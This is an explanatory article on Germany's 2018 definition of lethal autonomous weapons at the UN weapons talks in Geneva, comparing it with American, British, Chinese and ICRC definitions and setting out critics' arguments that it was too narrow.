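# Germany's definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva, and the criticism that it was too narrow

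## The Geneva talks and why the definition matters

Diplomats at the United Nations use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that attack without a person choosing the target. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree about which ones the term covers. In April 2018 Germany proposed a definition that described a machine that acts without any human involvement and can learn and develop self-awareness. Critics replied that this definition fitted only weapons of a distant future and left out the ones that armies were about to get. The broader term "autonomous weapon" covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whether or not a particular government would call it LAWS.

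### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1980 and in force since 1983. It had 128 parties in mid-2024. The rules on particular weapons are in five protocols attached to the convention, and a state must accept at least two of them to join. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States added the protocol on lasers in 1995 and the one on explosive remnants in 2003, so a sixth, on autonomous weapons, would follow an established pattern.

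The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 1996, for example, they tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them, and the states that wanted a ban made the Ottawa Treaty outside the convention.

Informal meetings of experts on LAWS began in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which has continued the discussion since 2017. The group has never agreed on a definition of LAWS. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had none.

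A ban covers only the weapons that fit its definition. The convention's own protocol on lasers, for example, prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not lasers that blind people as a side effect of some other use. A state might plan to build a drone that searches an area for tanks and strikes them without human approval. A ban on LAWS would prohibit this drone if LAWS are defined as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. If the definition also requires that the weapon be able to learn and be impossible to switch off, the state could vote for the ban, sign it, and still build the drone.

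Because the Geneva talks work by consensus, a major military power can block a treaty, and it has a reason to do so if the definition covers weapons it already owns. A very narrow definition may pass easily because no state would have to give anything up.

### Defining by function

Governments and organisations have defined autonomous weapons in two main ways. Functional definitions are based on what the weapon does without a human, while capability-based definitions are based on how advanced the machine is, for example whether it learns or sets its own goals.

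The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy, and it defined autonomous weapons by their function. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has activated it, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, so a weapon with only a sensor and a fixed rule qualifies if nobody has to intervene between a soldier switching it on and the weapon firing.

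The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, defined these weapons in nearly the same way. Its 2016 working definition covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The ICRC describes these functions as selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force that neutralises, damages or destroys it). *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares this definition with eleven others.

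The American text is less explicit about selection. Taddeo and Blanchard cite the scholar Heather Roff's objection that it is unclear whether "select" includes detecting the target. The Pentagon's glossary partly resolves this by defining target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged. Under the glossary, a weapon is still only "semi-autonomous" if a machine finds, tracks, identifies and ranks possible targets, as long as a person decides which of them to attack.

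People in the field often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a decision loop. Human Rights Watch (2013), which campaigns for a treaty, matched its own loop terms to the Pentagon's vocabulary:

| Loop term | What the person does | Pentagon's term in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Chooses the targets that the weapon attacks | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | Human-supervised autonomous |
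| Human out of the loop | Nothing further once the weapon is active | Autonomous |

A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is in-the-loop by this classification, even though nobody steers it after launch. Governments disagree about whether on-the-loop weapons are autonomous. The Pentagon counts them as autonomous because they can select and engage targets on their own, even if a supervisor can stop them.

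A wide definition restricts the United States little at home, because it subjects weapons to extra approval and does not ban them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that strike objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from these approvals.

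The 2023 revision barely changed the definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. An addition elsewhere in the glossary matters more. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the department now explains that a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group but a model of tank is not. An operator who tells a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target, and the weapon counts as autonomous.

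The directive may have been revised again. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, to update the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also mentions yearly reviews of key guidance. The 90 days ended in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether any new text changed the definition.

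### Defining by capability

The United Kingdom set a much higher threshold. The Ministry of Defence's definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard date to 2018, describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Based on that understanding and its perception of its surroundings, the system chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. In a paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2016, the British government went further, saying that the machine would understand what a commander wants to do and, more importantly, why. The main criterion is comprehension, and the British texts allow that a person may still be present.

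Taddeo and Blanchard argued in 2022 that no current AI system had that kind of understanding and that none was likely to gain it. Their point about policy does not depend on that forecast. The British government had said that it had no plans to develop or acquire such weapons, and the campaign group Article 36 answered that this kind of statement could sound progressive without limiting the weapons Britain actually builds. A House of Lords committee also found that Britain's approach differed from that of its partners, who look at whether a human intervenes.

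China's proposal of April 2018 is narrower still. It listed five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task
- no way to terminate the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations"

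If a weapon must meet every condition in this definition, anything with an off switch is excluded. So is any weapon that can tell targets apart. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot, so a ban based on this definition would add very little. China has supported a ban on using LAWS. In 2011, the People's Liberation Army had described something quite different, a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which is close to a functional definition.

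Capability-based definitions rely on a distinction between automatic and autonomous machines, and NATO's glossary gives a standard version. An automated system follows predetermined rules in response to inputs, and its results are predictable. An autonomous system decides and acts to reach a goal, using acquired knowledge and a changing picture of its situation, and its course of action may be unpredictable. A ship's close-in gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles matching set parameters is automatic under NATO's distinction and falls well short of the British definition. It is an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions because it selects and attacks targets.

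The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the German think tank SWP, Dahlmann and Dickow themselves separate air defence, which works in simple and clearly structured surroundings, from LAWS that could cope with complex and changing ones. But they doubt that words such as "automated" and "semi-autonomous" mark clear boundaries. Software already filters the data soldiers see and prepares the options they choose from, so much of the decision is made before a human makes the final choice. It is questionable whether those soldiers can follow how the options came about.

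It is still reasonable to pay attention to learning. Taddeo and Blanchard, who strongly criticise the British wording, also fault the American and ICRC definitions for leaving out adaptation. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment changes from the version that lawyers and engineers tested, which makes it harder to predict and review. France argued in 2016 that LAWS would most likely have to learn, since nobody can program every situation of a battle in advance. These are good reasons for strict rules on weapons that learn, but much weaker reasons for defining LAWS to exclude weapons that do not.

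Taddeo and Blanchard note that by 2022 Britain had adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system while keeping its own definitions from 2016 and 2018. NATO's definition does not require a machine to understand a commander's purpose, so Britain had more than one threshold for autonomy at the same time.

### The April 2018 session

The GGE spent two days, April 9 and 10, on what its agenda called "characterisation", a softer word than definition. UNODA's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) sets out four approaches offered by the chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill. The first was separation, in which states would set aside what clearly did not belong under the convention and then gather what clearly did. The second was accumulation, in which they would list every proposed characteristic and test each against technical, legal and humanitarian, or political and security criteria.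 The third, accountability, would start from the functions and decisions that people hand over to machines, avoid levels of autonomy, and keep states and humans answerable. The fourth would start from the consequences that states wanted or feared and work back to the weapons.

Delegations disagreed about how to approach a definition. Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recorded that France wanted to begin with what to exclude, while Germany preferred to build up a list of characteristics. Austria found cumulative definitions unhelpful and proposed asking how much human control was necessary. The United States saw no need for a specific working definition before states had agreed on a political outcome. Egypt observed that the label could cover anything from machines with free will to drones that humans fully control.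 The report's title comes from China's remark at the previous session that some delegations were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether LAWS existed. France, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria held that they did not. Russia insisted that no definition could include existing, highly automated weapons. It also advised against defining LAWS by the critical functions alone, in case this suggested that only humans may perform them. The ICRC replied that the defining characteristic was autonomy in the critical functions, not technical sophistication, and that some weapons already in service had such autonomy. Pakistan wanted the definition to include any system that can kill without human input.

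Both camps could be right, because the answer depends on which definition one starts with. Gill's summary recorded a feeling that the group could leave the question for later, along with lethality, the stop button and how far self-learning should count. This kept the talks moving, but it also postponed most of the points on which functional and capability-based definitions differ.

Shortly before the convention's review conference of November 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. According to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI had identified the targets. Under a functional definition, the swarm was an autonomous weapon in use. A government that uses the British test of 2018 or China's five characteristics could still say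 that LAWS do not exist. Germany's text, from the same April session, also defines LAWS by their capabilities.

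## What the German definition says

Germany's text of April 2018 is based on a definition that its defence ministry drafted in 2014, the year the Geneva meetings began. The draft exists in English and German. The physicist Jürgen Altmann quoted the German version, which the ministry had passed on privately, in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), a submission to a subcommittee of the German parliament.

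### The defence ministry's draft of 2014

In the English version, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one "primarily designed to directly cause lethal effects to human beings". It must also be able to "sense, rationalize, decide, act, evaluate and learn" without any human interaction or control. "Rationalize" evidently means "reason" here. The ministry added that "lethal" means aiming to kill or fatally injure one or more people.

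The German and English versions differ slightly. In the German version, the weapon's main purpose must be to use lethal force "allein gegen Personen" (solely against persons), but the English has no word for "solely". The German version also requires the machine to perceive its own internal state as well as its surroundings.

The ministry contrasted this weapon with a "highly/fully automated system". An automated system also needs no human intervention, but it works from a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs. Its behaviour is largely predictable, and it cannot define its own tasks and goals. A machine could therefore find and kill people without human involvement and still count as automated if it followed fixed rules.

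This wording was awkward because the governing parties had promised in their 2013 coalition agreement, which Dahlmann and Dickow quote, to work for a ban on "fully automated weapon systems that exclude humans" from the decision to use force. The following year, the ministry used the same adjective for machines that were not LAWS. The 2018 coalition agreement referred to "autonomous" weapon systems instead.

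The government later applied the distinction to its own armed forces. In an answer to the Greens, printed in the Bundestag's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), it said that Germany had no autonomous or even semi-autonomous weapons, only remotely controlled weapons and automated ones, which followed pre-programmed algorithms.

### Human targets and complete independence

Germany gave its statement on April 9, 2018, the first day of the session. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists Germany as speaking directly after China, so the delegates heard two capability-based definitions in a row.

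The opening sentence from 2018 repeats the draft almost word for word but begins "Germany rejects autonomous weapon systems which are". In 2014 the ministry was defining a term, whereas the 2018 sentence, taken literally, only identifies the autonomous weapons that Germany rejects. It leaves room for others that Germany might accept, such as autonomous machines built to attack objects. The account of autonomy comes afterwards.

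The target clause is now a little wider. It covers weapons designed to cause "lethal effects or other damage to human beings", so it includes machines meant to wound or incapacitate. It still excludes weapons designed mainly to destroy tanks or ships, even if they kill the crew.

The German ministry chose the narrower meaning of "lethal" in its draft, although a broader one was available. The Bundestag's technology assessment office pointed out in a 2020 report that English-speaking specialists often use the word to mean physically destructive. Diplomats had probably added it to the name "lethal autonomous weapons" only to keep cyber weapons out of the talks.

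The rejected weapons must also work "completely independently from human interaction or control". An operator who can call off an attack is interacting with the weapon, so this clause leaves out supervised weapons, which the American and British definitions both allow for.

It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone that can operate either by remote control or alone. Germany's phrase "designed to" could mean that the machine is able to act alone or that it always does. According to Pytlak, Switzerland said the next day that states should not rule out weapons that can change from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous, or weapons with an off switch.

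### The elements of autonomy

Germany then proposed an understanding of autonomy that would separate it from "automatization". It has five elements:

1. The system can perceive its environment, which includes interpreting what it senses.
2. It evaluates a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals".
3. It reasons and decides on "the most suited approach towards their realization".
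4. It starts actions based on these conclusions.
5. It does all this without any human involvement "once the system has been operationalized".

Under the fifth element, much as in the American definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if people build it, program it and switch it on, as long as nobody is involved afterwards.

The second and third elements are hard to reconcile. Grammatically, "their realization" refers to the pre-defined goals, so the machine would have to disregard those goals while assessing the situation and then look for the best way to achieve them.

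One solution is to read the goals in the third element as the machine's own. This agrees with the 2014 draft, where a system that cannot set its own goals is only automated. But almost no weapon would then meet the definition, because a weapon that an army sends on a mission has a goal that somebody defined in advance. Germany may instead have meant that the machine can understand situations its programmers did not foresee and work out how to complete the mission it was given. An army might want such a weapon, but the definition's wording does not describe it.

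The wording could also be a drafting mistake. If "without reference" were "with reference", the two elements would be consistent. If it is a mistake, the Foreign Office repeated it when it presented the same element again in March 2019.

### Learning and self-awareness

In the next paragraph of the statement, Germany described "a new quality of technology towards autonomy", which machines reach when they can learn and so "re-define their goals and/or develop new strategies". This sounds like a more advanced stage of autonomy, beyond the five elements. Because of the "and/or", it would include a machine that keeps the goals it was given and only improves its methods, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the second element.

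The next sentence makes the advanced stage a minimum requirement: "Having the ability to learn and develop self-awareness constitutes an indispensable attribute" of autonomous functions and weapons. Under this definition, a machine that has all five elements but cannot learn is not autonomous.

Germany did not specify when the learning must happen. Engineers can train image-recognition software on examples before a weapon enters service and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes. The references to new goals and to adapting to different situations suggest that Germany meant learning during use. On that reading, a weapon with frozen software, however well it recognises people, falls outside the definition.

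Germany did not define "self-awareness," the most puzzling term in the text. In ordinary English it suggests consciousness, but engineers could also use it for something much simpler, such as a machine's ability to keep track of its position, fuel and damage.

Some evidence supports the modest meaning. The German version of the 2014 draft already mentioned the machine's internal state. A Pentagon definition quoted by the Bundestag's assessment office similarly bases autonomy on an entity's knowledge and understanding of "the world, itself, and the situation". Germany also applied the requirement to "individual functions", and it is hard to imagine what consciousness would mean for a function such as steering.

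The definition, however, requires the machine to "develop" self-awareness, whereas engineers would normally build in a fuel sensor from the start. The German translations also differ. Altmann used "Selbsterfahrung" (experience of oneself) and gave "Selbstbewusstsein" (self-consciousness) as an alternative, while the assessment office wrote "Eigenwahrnehmung" (self-perception).

The modest meaning makes more sense in a technical definition, but the delegates in Geneva had no explanation of the term. According to the assessment office, Germany agreed with France that weapons meeting its definition did not yet exist.

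### How the conditions combine

| Condition | 2014 draft | 2018 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Designed mainly to kill people | Designed mainly to kill or otherwise harm people |
| Independence | No human interaction or control | The same, and no human involvement once the system is operational |
| Goals | Can set its own (implied by the contrast with automated systems) | Evaluates situations without pre-defined goals |
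| Learning | Required | Required, and "indispensable" |
| Self-awareness | Perceives its internal state (German version only) | Can develop self-awareness |

A weapon must meet all of these conditions to fall within the category that Germany rejected. Germany joined the target and independence clauses with "and", required "all of the above" to happen without human involvement, and called learning and self-awareness indispensable.

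Under the German definition, a drone that searches an area for tanks and destroys them without human approval is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because it does not target people. A version that hunts soldiers would meet the target clause but would still be excluded if it followed a fixed program. If it could learn in flight, it would be excluded as long as a supervisor could stop it. Without a supervisor, it would still need self-awareness to qualify, and possibly the freedom to choose its own goals. Each of these excluded versions selects and attacks targets without human approval.

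### The pledge

The statement ends by saying that Germany therefore does not intend to develop or acquire weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about whether to use weapons against individuals. Pytlak recorded that, at the meeting, Germany linked this to the principle that humans must keep the ultimate decision in matters of life and death.

The phrase about excluding the human factor comes from this pledge, not from the defining features. The Bundestag's assessment office conflated the two. Its summary gives the pledge first, then presents the weapons Germany rejects as the specific form of that pledge. The office then criticises the definition for emphasising the complete exclusion of the human factor. The confusion is understandable, since the definition itself makes a similar demand by requiring complete independence from human control.

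But the pledge and the definition cover different weapons. The pledge does not mention learning or self-awareness. It would rule out a machine with fixed rules if humans had no part in the decision to use it against people, although that machine would not be autonomous under the German definition.

A weapon might also meet the definition without being ruled out by the pledge. The definition covers what happens after somebody has switched the weapon on, whereas the pledge concerns decisions about its "employment". Suppose a commander decides to launch a self-aware weapon that learns and chooses its own human targets. The weapon meets the definition, and Germany rejects it in the first sentence of the statement. But a human took part in the decision to employ it, so Germany could arguably acquire it without breaking the letter of the pledge. If "employment" means each individual attack, the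 pledge is much stricter. Pytlak's account has "deployment" instead, which fits the looser reading better.

The pledge is also only a statement of intent. It covers developing and acquiring weapons, and Germany did not propose it as a rule for other states.

### Germany's reasons

Germany told the other delegations not to treat agreeing on a working definition as a goal in itself. It argued that they needed to understand what regulation they wanted before they could settle on a definition. This is reasonable, because a ban needs a precise definition, but states can agree on a general principle of human control without first deciding which machines are autonomous.

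In July 2018 the German government told the Bundestag that it would first seek a political declaration on effective human control over all future weapons, with a ban on LAWS as its eventual aim. A requirement for self-awareness would add nothing to such a declaration, but in a ban it could determine whether the treaty applied to any weapon at all.

Germany also said in April that it did not want to confine the definition to lethal systems. Pytlak noted that Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had come to see the word "lethal" as unhelpful and possibly problematic. The phrase "other damage" only partly met Germany's aim, because the damage still had to be to human beings. The ICRC preferred the term "use of force", which also covers attacks on objects.

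The statement probably did not give Germany a settled national definition. In it, Germany offered its account of autonomy as an "understanding" for the working purposes of the GGE, and Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in March 2019 that Germany had no working definition of LAWS. They urged the defence ministry to develop one, as the Pentagon had done in its directive.

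## The criticism and how far it holds

Altmann makes the most detailed case against the German definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for a German conference on artificial intelligence. He considered Germany's position "even more problematic" than Britain's, and presented the same objections to a Bundestag subcommittee that November.

### Weapons aimed at objects

Altmann began with the target clause. It exempts weapons aimed at objects although, as Altmann told the subcommittee, there may be people inside them.

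His larger worry was war between evenly matched opponents. Armies have a military need for autonomous attack only against an equal, because remotely controlled drones are safe enough against a much weaker enemy. He imagined two fleets of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range in a crisis. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so each side would have to program its machines to shoot back at the first sign of attack. A computer might then mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's exhaust and start a war that neither government wanted. Testing could not rule this out, because the two sides would never test their programs against each other. The machines in this scenario fire at other machines, so a treaty with the German target clause would not reduce the danger.

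Altmann also denied that the word "lethal" in the name of the talks justified the clause. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired the first expert meetings, had told him that nobody intended the word to exclude non-lethal weapons or weapons against equipment.

There is some case for treating human targets and equipment differently. Pytlak recorded that Sweden wanted to explore this distinction because some autonomous weapons operate in places, such as the sea, where they have no humanitarian impact. In its statement to the April session, *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC suggested that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons against people altogether, while limits on weapons against objects would depend on the risk to human life. But the ICRC considered both kinds to be autonomous weapons and wanted states to discuss both.

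### The person at the switch

Altmann next asked what it means to "completely exclude" the human. If a soldier activates a weapon that then searches for targets by itself, a human has arguably taken part, and he thought the German wording allowed this reading.

He was right about Germany's pledge, but the objection does not work against the definition, which concerns human involvement after the system is operational.

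Germany's other statements from that year were stricter than the pledge. In *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Beck (2018) quote Germany as saying that humans must keep sufficient control "at least over the critical functions" of their weapons to be sure of obeying the laws of war. A soldier who only launches a weapon that searches for targets has little control over which target it selects. Germany thus used the ICRC's critical functions when it described the control humans should have, but not when it defined the weapons.

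### Self-awareness and the timetable

Altmann's third objection was to the requirement that LAWS be able to learn and be self-aware. He told the subcommittee that AI would not achieve true self-awareness for a long time, so LAWS as Germany defined them, and the problems they would cause, lay indefinitely far in the future. But within five to ten years, he said, armies could deploy many weapons that chose and attacked targets without human control but could neither learn nor become self-aware. He wanted states to ban these weapons first.

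Counted from 2019, his forecast covers 2024 to 2029. The drone attack near Bakhmut, in which AI reportedly identified the soldiers who died, came at the start of that period.

The objection is weaker if "self-awareness" is meant in the modest sense, because engineers could readily build machines that have it. But the weapons Altmann had in mind would still fall outside the definition because they do not learn.

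He also doubted the defence ministry's contrast between autonomous systems and automated ones, whose behaviour the ministry called largely predictable. Complex software is brittle, he argued, and nobody can determine a weapon's surroundings in advance. An opponent may do something that never came up in testing. Machines with fixed rules can therefore behave unexpectedly too, which weakens the case for leaving them out of the definition.

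### The Red Cross's argument

The ICRC had reached a similar conclusion in April 2018. It did not name any government in its statement, so its objection applied to all definitions of this kind, including the British and Chinese ones.

The ICRC had a legal reason for judging weapons by human control and not by technological sophistication. Only humans apply the laws of war and have to obey them, so a commander who launches an attack must make certain judgements however sophisticated the weapon is. A simple weapon can make that duty just as hard to fulfil as a more advanced one.

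The organisation also urged delegates to work from real weapons and near-term developments. Otherwise they risked overlooking the small steps by which weapons become more autonomous.

The ICRC also says that a weapon beyond human control would already be unlawful by its nature. If that is correct, a ban based on Germany's definition, which covers only machines that act "completely independently" of human control, would mostly repeat existing law. The definition leaves out the harder cases, which are weapons that a person launches and partly controls.

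### Academics and parliamentary advisers

In May 2018, a month after the Geneva session, a task force of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and colleagues, 2018). The task force urged the German government to adopt a simple definition like the ICRC's. It argued that definitions requiring human-like understanding push autonomous weapons into "some undetermined technological future" and do not help the debate. It used the British definition as its example and did not analyse the German text. It also suspected that some states might prolong the argument about definitions to slow the talks down.

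The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want a ban, made the same case in Geneva without naming any state. Its chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, warned delegates in April against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" (ICRAC, 2018). He said it does not matter which computing methods make a weapon autonomous in its critical functions.

In August, ICRAC agreed with Estonia and Finland, which had argued in a paper that complex definitions were the wrong approach. The two countries had distinguished autonomy, in which a machine carries out a given task by itself, from "true independence", in which it decides its own ultimate goals. If its second element is read strictly, the German definition covers only machines that are independent in this sense.

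These critics were a small, connected group. Altmann helped found ICRAC in 2009 and commented on a draft of the Böll report. Sharkey co-wrote the report with the political scientist Frank Sauer, who led the task force and attended the Geneva talks with ICRAC. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag criticised the German wording directly in its full report of 2020. The office's short summary, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), does not discuss that wording but describes problems with both narrow and broad definitions of autonomy. If autonomy requires human-like intelligence and consciousness, it is "highly speculative" whether autonomous weapons will ever exist. If it only means acting without constant human control, a mine that explodes under a certain weight is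 autonomous too.

A researcher also called the defence ministry's definition too narrow at a parliamentary committee hearing in 2020, according to the legal scholar Lorenz Rubner in *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020). Rubner thought Germany's similar definition at the Geneva talks left some questions open, but found more disagreement over whether to seek a binding treaty.

### Campaigners and the treaty

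Many campaigners criticised Germany's refusal to back a treaty, which is a separate matter from its definition. Thomas Küchenmeister of the German organisation Facing Finance told Werkhäuser (2019), in *There Is Growing Resistance to Killer Robots Powered by Artificial Intelligence*, that non-binding declarations were not enough and that Germany should join the 28 countries calling for a ban. In March 2019, Human Rights Watch asked Germany to open treaty negotiations with like-minded states (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2020). Both demands would have made sense even if Germany had used the ICRC's definition.

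The government replied that it favoured a ban in principle but was proposing a political declaration as a tactic to keep countries such as the United States in the talks. ECFR's *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an analysis published after the August 2018 session, gives less flattering motives: Germany wanted a joint position with France, which opposed a full ban, and may have worried about restricting its AI research too early. Sharkey told Werkhäuser that such declarations gave opponents of a ban "perfect cover".

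The campaign's own definition, given in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), described LAWS as systems that identify, select and apply force to targets without meaningful human control. It set no threshold for intelligence, so a ban based on it could apply to weapons that cannot learn.

The two disputes affect each other. Altmann observed that the British definition made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to say that autonomous weapons were many years away, which suggested there was no urgency. Germany's definition encourages the same conclusion.

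### Maas's appeal at the United Nations

Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, spoke much more urgently at the UN General Assembly on September 28, 2018. He said killer robots sounded like science fiction but "may very soon become deadly reality", and asked other countries to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons" before it was too late.

Altmann found that Maas's remarks fit neither the definition nor Germany's absence from the group of states calling for a ban. Five months earlier, Germany had called self-awareness indispensable to autonomy. If Maas was using that definition, it is hard to see why he expected the weapons "very soon". He may have meant simpler machines that kill without human control, but the definition does not cover those.

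It was also unclear to Altmann which initiative Maas meant. In Geneva, Germany and France were proposing a political declaration. The German word in the speech, "Ächtung", can mean condemning something as well as outlawing it. Translations of the related verb in the 2018 coalition agreement differ. Rubner wrote that the parties wanted to "condemn" autonomous weapons worldwide, while the ECFR analysis used "proscribed" and Sauer wrote of "a global ban". A declaration could condemn the weapons without prohibiting them in law. But the English version of the speech uses "ban", and most listeners would have expected a treaty.

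### Four weapons under both definitions

The functions of several real weapons are well enough documented to test whether the German definition covers only futuristic machines.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. According to Amoroso and colleagues, it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly and, if not, dives at the source.

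Some ships have a defence system that, in automatic mode, detects fast incoming missiles by radar and then aims a cannon or launches a missile at them. The SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun at the Korean demilitarised zone, has an option to shoot autonomously, although Altmann wrote that nobody seemed to be using it.

Brimstone is a British air-launched anti-tank missile. In one mode, the operator marks a particular target with a laser. In the other, the operator loads data about the type of target and the boundaries of a search area, and the missile finds and attacks armoured vehicles there without further intervention.

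| Weapon | Designed mainly to harm people? | Documented learning and self-awareness? | German definition | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | No, it attacks radars | No | Not covered | Covered |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | No, it attacks missiles | No | Not covered | Covered in automatic mode |
| SGR-A1 | Presumably, as a sentry gun | No | Not covered | Covered if it shoots autonomously |
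| Brimstone | No, it attacks armoured vehicles | No | Not covered | Covered in search mode |

The critics' claim holds for all four. The sentry gun is the most revealing case. It probably meets the target clause and could shoot without human approval, but Germany's definition excludes it because it cannot learn or develop self-awareness.

If Germany deleted the target clause, none of the four weapons would qualify, because they would still fail the tests for learning and self-awareness. If it deleted those tests instead, the sentry gun could qualify when it fired without supervision, but the other three still would not. The requirements for learning and self-awareness make the definition futuristic, and the target clause narrows it further.

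The critics disagreed about Harpy. In 2019 Altmann listed it among the "precursors" of autonomous weapons and wrote that autonomous weapons proper did not yet exist, although Harpy meets the American and ICRC definitions he recommended. Sauer wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a working paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS), that experts unanimously regarded Harpy as an existing LAWS, which evidently overstated their agreement.

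Harpy also supports the ICRC's point about sophistication. The drone can recognise an enemy radar, but it cannot distinguish one at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. This lack of sophistication creates a serious problem under the laws of war.

### The air-defence problem

A functional definition also covers weapons that few people want to ban. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a machine can react faster. Kayser and Beck recorded that Greece told the GGE in 2018 that highly autonomous defensive weapons had not raised questions of legality, even though they sometimes acted fully autonomously because time was short.

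Germany had a direct interest in a narrow definition. Its armed forces use MANTIS, a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, and Patriot, an air-defence missile system that Sauer considered capable of selecting and engaging targets autonomously. The Böll task force named Germany among the states concerned about the status of such weapons. A narrow definition excludes them from the start, so governments do not have to negotiate an exception for each system they own.

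Altmann accepted part of this argument. He told the subcommittee that a ban with a functional definition would need an explicit exception for short-range defences with an automatic mode.

Sauer had already suggested rules that Germany could write for its own forces. Fully autonomous defences would be allowed only under time pressure and against direct attacks by inanimate military objects. They could carry out only a few pre-programmed actions with highly predictable effects, in uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians was very low. They would also have to be permanently installed, for example on a ship or in a military camp. The task force wanted operators to monitor such systems constantly, and it wanted the systems designed so that they could not be directed at people or at objects with people inside. A ship's missile defence could meet these conditions, but Harpy could not,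 because it roams in search of targets, and neither could Brimstone in its search mode.

An exception of this kind could erode. The task force warned that an army might connect MANTIS to a larger system that located the attackers and fired back at them without human intervention. Other old weapons would also cause disputes. Sauer thought some sea mines might fall under a functional definition and proposed deciding on them case by case.

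Sauer also understated the risks of air defence when he wrote that autonomous defence against shells and missiles had never caused significant problems. Altmann pointed out that American Patriot missiles hit friendly forces in the Iraq war of 2003. Even an accepted system needs rules about where it may operate and who supervises it. A treaty could include such rules in an exception, but it would not apply to a system that its definition leaves out.

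Germany might want a narrow definition to protect air defences, but that does not explain the requirement for self-awareness, because the target clause already excludes weapons designed to destroy missiles and shells. The self-awareness requirement affects weapons designed to attack people, such as the sentry gun.

Functional definitions have another weakness that exceptions do not fix. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that the focus on selecting and attacking targets leaves "a broad grey area", because one part of a network may decide to kill while another carries out the decision. It can then be unclear which part is responsible. The German definition does not solve this problem, since it describes a single machine that senses, reasons and acts.

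In April 2018 the ICRC had suggested a way to avoid the air-defence problem. States could describe autonomous weapons broadly and then decide which limits to apply, rather than begin by defining the weapons that worried them. The GGE's draft *Rolling Text* of December 2025 follows this approach in its characterisation of LAWS. It includes any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. A ship's automatic missile defence and Brimstone in its search mode both fit this description, so states would have to decide in the rules which of them to allow.

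## Whether Germany changed its position

In its later texts, Germany no longer described autonomous weapons as machines that can learn and develop self-awareness. But it still wanted to ban only a small group of them, and its criteria for that group resemble parts of the 2018 statement.

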